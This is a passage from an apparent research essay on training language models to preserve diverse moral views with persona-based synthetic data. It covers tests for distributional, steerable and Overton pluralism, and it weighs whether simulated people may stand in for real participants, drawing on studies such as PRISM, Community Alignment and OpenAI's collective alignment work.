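| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rating chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

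Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Individual ratings worked better than majority votes, which supports this conclusion, but averaged ratings worked almost as well even though averaging also erases disagreement. Choosing a rating at random, which keeps some minority ratings, did slightly worse than the majority vote. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having finer-grained or more plentiful ratings. The unanimous set was also small, since people disagreed about 85% of the responses. Lower toxicity is a goal most people share, so the result doesn't show that keeping every rating preserves minority moral views.

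### One model for everyone

Most developers want a single model that can adapt to its users, and PERSONA's benchmark measures how far prompting alone can achieve this. Castricato and colleagues split their pairs equally between training and testing, but the experiments in the main text don't train a model. They give an existing model a question and a persona, and a judge model playing that persona decides whether the answer needs revising to suit it. Without the persona's description, models succeeded about 5% of the time. Every model did best when it first summarised the parts of the description relevant to the question and then answered. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. It is unclear whether reasoning step by step helps, because the text reports lower scores and a figure caption reports higher ones. GPT-4 is again the judge, so a model could score well just by agreeing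 with GPT-4 about what a persona wants.

Training a single model to adapt can work better than ordinary post-training. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) first measured how much post-training had damaged this ability in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They gave the models descriptions of tasks or people, followed by examples such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next item. The post-trained versions were significantly less accurate than the pretrained ones in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in 7.

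Their remedy is a form of supervised fine-tuning on more than 40 data sources, many of which record how individual people answer. Each training sequence contains a description of a person and a series of their answers in random order. The model is trained to predict only the answers, which requires it to update its estimate of who is speaking after each one. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model must infer it from the answers alone. It is important to make only one pass through the data, because a model trained repeatedly on the same examples starts to memorise them and becomes overconfident. PLURAL's models, by contrast, became more distinct with a second pass, so the right amount of training depends on whether the developer wants to keep groups distinct or preserve the proportions within a mix.

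On World Values Survey answers left out of training, the Gemma versions' top guesses were right about equally often, but the probabilities they gave to people's actual answers differed greatly.

| Version of Gemma | Top guess correct | Typical probability of the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1% | 22% |
| Ordinary post-training | 40.4% | 2% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 26% |

The last column converts the average loss into a probability. An ordinary post-trained model often guesses the most common answer correctly but gives every other answer a probability near zero, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the problem. Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained models' accuracy on the held-out multiple-choice tests, doing better in 3 of 15 comparisons and worse in 2. Sorensen and colleagues also report better matches with human answer distributions on new datasets.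 These results are for one general model and mostly for human data. It is not yet known whether simulated answers would work as well in the same format, and the model would presumably learn any errors in the personas.

Personas are unnecessary if the only goal is to get the percentages right. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model directly on the share of Americans who chose each answer in OpinionQA. On new questions, the average distance from the real distribution fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A single temperature adjustment without this training lowered it to 0.17, so just making the model less certain achieved more than half of the improvement.

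Open-ended answers were harder to learn. Jo also trained a model on *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. The total variation distance fell by only 7 points, to 67. On about a fifth of the new questions, the model still produced none of the answers people had given. It also unexpectedly lost some of its ability to write creatively, which tests of opinion would not detect. Moral reasons are longer and more varied than game-show answers, so their proportions are likely to be even harder to learn.

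A developer can also use several models to generate the training data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama models on answers to general questions written by people, by one Llama model, or by four models from different companies. They then used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained models' output was to the original Llama, where 1 means completely predictable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the original's own output scored 1.30. Training on one source lowered the score to 1.26, four sources raised it to 1.38, and human data raised it to 2.68. Using four sources countered the narrowing, but moved the score only about 6% of the way from the original model's to that of the model trained on human data.

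The single source was a Llama model, like the model being trained, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using several sources from the harm of training a Llama model on Llama text. Schaffelder and Gatt measured wording rather than values, and the four models could have phrased the same default view in four styles. Using several models might still stop one model's error from dominating a group's texts, since Ratto found that models sometimes misrepresent a group in different directions.

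### Personas in production training

Commercial developers already train on persona-based data. Greco and colleagues report that NVIDIA used Nemotron-Personas to train two models. Nemotron 3 Super used it for simulated tool users and long-document tasks, and Nemotron 3 Nano used it for instruction-following, general chat and safety data. The Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese edition to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, which raised a model's accuracy on legal questions from 15.3% to 79.3%. Another company simulated elderly users to test a model's safety, and further training cut the success rate of 100 attack prompts from 6% to 0%.

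Greco and colleagues list accuracy, leaderboard positions and attack rates as outcomes. These suit the projects' purposes, but none measures whether a model's values became more diverse. In most of the projects, the persona also seems to determine who is asking rather than what the model answers. A thousand personas could ask about their ageing parents in different ways and all receive the same default reply. Such data may help a model understand its users better, but it would not preserve the shopkeeper's view. Greco and colleagues also acknowledge that filtering can remove rare cases.

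### A test for each kind of pluralism

A developer needs to compare the final model with the one they started from and with one trained on the same number of synthetic texts written without personas. Without the second comparison, the developer can't tell whether the personas made the difference or whether any further training would have. The test questions should be new, and some should concern situations absent from the training data, because a model can memorise that people in group C house their parents without learning how they would think about a disabled brother.

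To test distributional pluralism, the developer can ask the final model the same question 1,000 times with no persona, at the temperature users will get, and have a second model classify the stances. The share of yes answers should be within about 3 points of the 35.7% target, allowing for chance. The test doesn't work at temperature 0, where even a perfectly calibrated model would answer no every time. The stances alone also can't show whether group C's view survived, because its members account for only 18 of the 357 expected yes answers. The developer should therefore also count the replies that treat the house as the family's. About 18 are expected, so chance would not plausibly explain finding none.

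To test steerability, the developer has to ask the model for each viewpoint. Dierking and colleagues count a question as a success only if the model follows both the instruction to answer from one side and the instruction to answer from the other. This rule is worth copying because a model that always says yes would otherwise score 50%. They also list the answers in both orders and test free text separately. Some of their partly trained models no longer picked the opposing answer from a list but could still argue for it in their own words, so a multiple-choice test can exaggerate the loss of steerability. When steering fails, asking the model which of two answers expresses the requested view shows whether it has stopped recognising the view or is declining to give it. For named groups, the developer also has to repeat the comparisons with members' own texts, because the final model can introduce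 stereotypes that were not in its training data.

To measure Overton pluralism, the developer can collect the considerations that members of each group raised in their own words, ask the model the question neutrally, and check which considerations a single reply explains accurately. The results should be reported separately for each view, because a model that covers nine considerations out of ten has an excellent average even if it always omits the one from the same view. The Spectrum Tuning experiments include a related measure for tasks with many correct answers, which counts the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. It shows whether a model can produce the whole range, but a model could score well while giving each user only one view.

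A model that passes the distributional test by giving one view per reply fails the Overton test completely. The developer should therefore choose the main test before training and run it again on the version users will receive, in case later training has weakened the result. The developer should also run ordinary safety tests at that point, because Schaffelder and Gatt found that fine-tuning on either human or synthetic data can remove a model's safeguards, and that models trained on synthetic data tended to give more usable harmful answers than those trained on human data.

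## Deciding whether simulated people may stand in for real ones

The developer could build personas that pass every test, and a final model that accurately explains group C's view of the family house, without asking anyone in group C. It could also pay 96 members to judge some texts and then leave them out of every later decision. Some critics think both are wrong, however good the texts are.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make the best-known version of this argument. They reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with models, three of them from companies selling the service. Fourteen promised more speed or scale, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protection for participants. With some additions from later work, the objection to such proposals runs as follows:

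1. Taking part lets people give or refuse consent, influence the result and say things that nobody expected.
2. A simulation gives them none of this, even when it is accurate.
3. Cheap simulation removes the developer's incentive to ask them.
4. Simulated people should therefore not stand in for real ones.

### What taking part gives people

Agnew and colleagues note that participants can withhold data, drop out, complain or resist. Someone who sees unethical conduct can report it to a regulator or a journalist, which a persona in a prompt will not do.

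In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, 19 researchers repeated their own interviews with a model as the participant. One had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information, but some drivers she interviewed had contradicted her, with one saying, "I get all the information I need about my work history." The model seldom disputed a question's premise unless told to. Another researcher had interviewed a gig worker who clearly knew more about a sensitive practice than he wanted to discuss. A model might simply answer the same question, which would take away the worker's choice to keep quiet. Several researchers also said that people come to interviews because they want to be heard.

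Participation often gives people less power than the first premise assumes. Agnew and colleagues themselves warn that taking part in a process is different from having power over it. A crowd worker who ranks four answers can quit but cannot change the questions. Replacing that worker with a model therefore takes away much less power than replacing members of group C who help decide what the dataset is for.

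### What a perfect simulation would still lack

The objection is appealing partly because current models misrepresent many minorities. Agnew and colleagues class invented facts, outdated attitudes and missing minority views as practical obstacles that better models may overcome, but they argue that the conflict with participation would remain. We can test this claim by imagining a perfect simulation of group C, in which every persona gives exactly the answers, objections and digressions that its real counterpart would.

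The simulations would then include the unexpected remarks. The simulated shopkeeper would say that the house belongs to the family, and simulated drivers would contradict the researcher. This part of the second premise is mostly an objection to inaccurate simulations. But the developer could still delete the persona's remark without anyone else knowing, whereas the real shopkeeper could repeat his to the neighbours or a newspaper.

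Consent would be missing. The simulation might correctly predict that the shopkeeper would let the developer use his family's story, but that doesn't give the developer permission, any more than correctly predicting that he would lend his van gives a neighbour permission to take it. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego and then acts on Diego himself. The model may spare him a bad treatment, but if the clinic takes the model's prediction as his agreement, he loses his say in what happens to him.

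Influence would be missing too, because the developer decides how much the personas have. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that legitimate authority needs the consent of the people subject to it, and that they must be able to understand and shape the arrangements. The paper is about government, and an AI company is not a state, but the comparison is still useful because few people would accept a perfect election forecast in place of an election. A vote lets people remove a government, and it is also the only way to check whether the forecast was right.

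Personas also need to be checked, because people's views change and a simulation that is perfect this year may be wrong next year. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model trained on data from before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March 2018. A developer who had stopped asking people could not notice such a change.

The Pew Research Center found large errors for some groups when it tested synthetic respondents, but it also gives a reason for interviewing only real people that does not depend on those errors. In its *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, says that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is to ask real people. A poll offers only limited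 participation, since Pew chooses the questions and the people it invites, but those who answer know that they have been asked and can decline.

Accuracy can also make a simulation more dangerous. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes a simulation of how immigrants behave, which one government could use to design better services and another to find the most effective strategy for deportations. A perfect simulation of group C could show a property company which arguments would persuade families to sell their houses.

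The second premise therefore holds for consent and influence, but how much each matters depends on the use. A developer hardly needs permission to generate a good argument for taking in a parent, just as a novelist needs none to invent a shopkeeper. Consent matters more when a text draws on somebody's interview or is used to tell users what group C believes. Influence matters most when the developer decides which answers the model gives people by default, including members of group C.

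### Whether developers would stop asking

The premise about incentives is a prediction about how organisations behave, and the price difference makes it plausible. *MetaPersona* (2026) reports a method that builds a set of personas for less than $0.50 per task, whatever the size of the set. The interviews behind Park and colleagues' agents cost $60 per participant in pay. *Cognitive Digital Twins* adds that institutions may prefer simulations because real participants are more resistant as well as slower and more expensive. Real participants can ask who profits from the model, for example, which a persona from group C will not do.

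Several of the researchers in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* feared that simulation would encourage people to cut corners. One of them, who works with deaf people, thought it could also destroy the trust of communities that researchers have exploited before. If so, a developer who simulates group C now may find its members less willing to talk later.

People who are no longer asked for their views may also start hearing the simulation's version of them. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about political leaders learning from AI what the public thinks and then repeating it to the public. A model trained on personas could similarly repeat simulated views to a teenager from group C who asks what the community expects of children.

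None of these works measures whether organisations that simulate people consult fewer real ones, and there are some signs that simulation need not have this effect. *MetaPersona* says that simulated answers should not replace engagement with affected communities on consequential decisions. Agarwal and colleagues paid 176 people to judge the models they trained on synthetic data. But companies that use the method do not have to follow *MetaPersona*'s warning, and academic researchers have to satisfy reviewers who expect human evidence. A company that simulates people seems likely to consult fewer real ones if nobody outside it requires consultation.

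### The case for simulating people anyway

Defenders of simulation can reply that the way developers now ask people leaves out most of the world. Agarwal and colleagues wanted judges in five countries, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They built PLURAL's synthetic data from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. Those people were answering a survey rather than a request for training data, so PLURAL does not solve the problem of consent. But it does bring some of what they said into training, for 20 countries so far, and the same procedure could cover the rest.

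Participation also takes time, and small groups have less of it to give. If a community has 500 adults and 20 developers each want a sample large enough for a margin of error of 10 points, each adult will receive about three requests on average, or about nine for a margin of 5 points. Many of the questions would concern painful subjects, such as a father's violence, and *'Simulacrum of Stories'* notes that repeated questions about such experiences can traumatise people again. A single simulation shared by the developers would spare the community most of these requests.

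Simulation could protect people for whom speaking is dangerous. A man in group C who refuses to house his father, for example, might lose his family's support if they recognised his answer. Agnew and colleagues concede that the technical faults of current models do not weaken this argument for simulation. But protecting people this way means deciding for them that the risk is not worth taking, and some may prefer to speak anonymously. A simulation can also expose the people it is meant to protect. If a model has learned from an online forum how workers secretly resist their employers, its personas may reveal those tactics to researchers the workers never meant to tell.

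The most serious reply is that without simulated participation, a group often has no representation at all. The objection compares using personas with consulting group C properly, but many developers would instead train on a single model's default answers, also without group C's consent or influence. Adding personas takes nothing away from the group's members, and it may give the teenager a recognisable account of what her grandparents believe.

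Luo and colleagues would reject this reply, at least for simulations that inform government policy. Their rule is not to simulate a population without its participation. Where validation with a marginalised group is impossible, they would leave the group out and say so prominently. They worry that once a provisional simulation enters the official record, later work will treat it as an established baseline. The same could happen to a dataset that lists group C among the communities it covers, because the listing hides the gap. However, a strict ban would most harm the groups that are hardest to reach.

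I think the reply justifies less than its defenders want. It supports using personas that have passed the earlier accuracy tests, provided they are labeled as not reviewed by any member of group C and the developer has a plan to replace them. It does not justify claiming that group C has been represented. The reply is also weak when a large company uses it, because paying 333 members of group C for interviews would cost about $20,000. A company that says it has no alternative has usually decided not to spend the money, unless members are unwilling to be interviewed or could not be interviewed safely.

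### What real participation has achieved and cost

Three projects show what developers and researchers have done so far with real people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded people's conversations with 21 models in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, came later and is much larger. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company gathered public input on the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

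| Project | People | Countries | What they contributed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75, but the US and UK supplied over 40% | 8,011 conversations with ratings | English speakers only; mostly White, Western and educated |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 233,319 choices, 44% with written reasons | Only five countries |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 | 19, with a third of the people in the US | Rankings, reasons and their own criteria | Had to read English; did not review the final proposals |

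PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, for a total of about £15,750. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. If each choice took two minutes, its total would be between $218,000 and $700,000. The extra spending bought much better language coverage, with 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons in languages other than English, compared with 1% of PRISM's.

PRISM's participants could say things that its designers had not anticipated. They chose their own topics, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. When asked which qualities mattered in a model, 332 of them used an optional box to add their own. They also disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 out of 100. A developer who generates personas to preserve moral views would probably never think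 to ask the personas whether a model should reflect their values.

However, the participants could only rate the answers that models gave them, and those were so alike that recruiting more people would not have helped. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested whether a model could learn particular values from PRISM's responses. A judge model picked whichever response was closer to, say, traditional values, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on its picks. The trained models expressed those values more strongly than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance.

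OpenAI's participants had some influence over the rules. Each ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, and a model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process. In one case, a researcher read people's reasons and inferred that they wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated analysis had missed this preference.

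Before this exercise, OpenAI funded a trial with 500 people sampled to represent the US population, as *OpenAI x DFT* describes. Teams that received OpenAI grants for similar work had trouble recruiting people with poor access to technology. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in public feedback, so cheap simulation has not ended such work there.

None of these projects was designed to sample a small moral community. If group C made up 2% of the US population, PRISM's representative American sample of 300 would include about six of its members, and OpenAI's American sample would include about seven. Human data of this kind can leave out group C almost as thoroughly as synthetic data does. Enlarging these samples would help slowly, and recruiting directly from the group would help much more.

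### Combining simulated and real people

A developer can use simulation to find questions worth asking and then put them to real people. This answers the objection that simulation denies people consent and influence, because the data still comes from people who agreed to provide it. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) describes a consultation on a fictional city's plans in which participants could question two AI agents. It suggests that a simulated audience could have predicted questions about cost and timing, but the criticism and ideas in the study came from the human participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* likewise argues against using its simulated Koreans in place of the public in policy decisions. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whom Karpas interviewed, would allow political parties to use synthetic focus groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding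 whether to join an alliance.

Community Alignment used a version of this to give people a wider choice of responses. For the opening question of each conversation, a model wrote three responses meant to differ from one another, the researchers added a default response from Llama, and annotators picked their favorite. In a test on everyday prompts, asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. When the researchers repeated the training experiment with responses written this way, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen values more strongly than the original models 70–90% of the time. The danger is that people will consider only the views the model suggests. If no suggestion treats the house as the family's, no question or answer will mention that view, so the developer should start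 with an open question to members and only then add the model's suggestions.

The developer can also build personas from consenting people who may withdraw. The shopkeeper would agree to an interview, to its use in a persona and to the kinds of text the persona may write. This answers the point about consent, and the right to withdraw gives him some influence. It does little to capture his unexpected remarks, because the persona is based only on what he said that day. Agnew and colleagues suggest letting participants supervise their substitutes, which would help with this. If each of 333 interviewees checked ten new texts a year, at three minutes each and $30 an hour, they would be paid about $5,000 a year in total. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by giving people AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf, and criticises earlier simulations for treating the people they simulate as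 secondary.

Withdrawal protects the shopkeeper but not his neighbours. They never agreed to anything, yet a text about what "people in group C believe" describes them too. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues more generally that a community's ability to contest a system is more than the sum of its members' individual rights.

Community control over release is meant to fill that gap. A panel of members would decide whether the developer may publish the data or train on it, and whether the texts may carry the group's name. This gives the group influence, and it is the only one of the three arrangements that directly addresses the premise about incentives, because the developer needs the panel's permission to finish. Luo and colleagues also want communities involved earlier, in choosing what to simulate and checking the results against their own experience. They regard a review after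 the work is done as token participation.

A panel made up mostly of elders might block the texts of the 10% who reject the duty, so the rule that a majority of judges cannot delete an unpopular view should apply to the panel too. The panel must still be able to veto the dataset as a whole, so the developer must be prepared to pay for a dataset and never use it. After a veto, Group C would be missing from the final model, as it would have been if nobody had asked, but by its own choice. Agnew and colleagues also allow that a community may prefer to hand the work over to a simulation. The developer can find out by asking the community.
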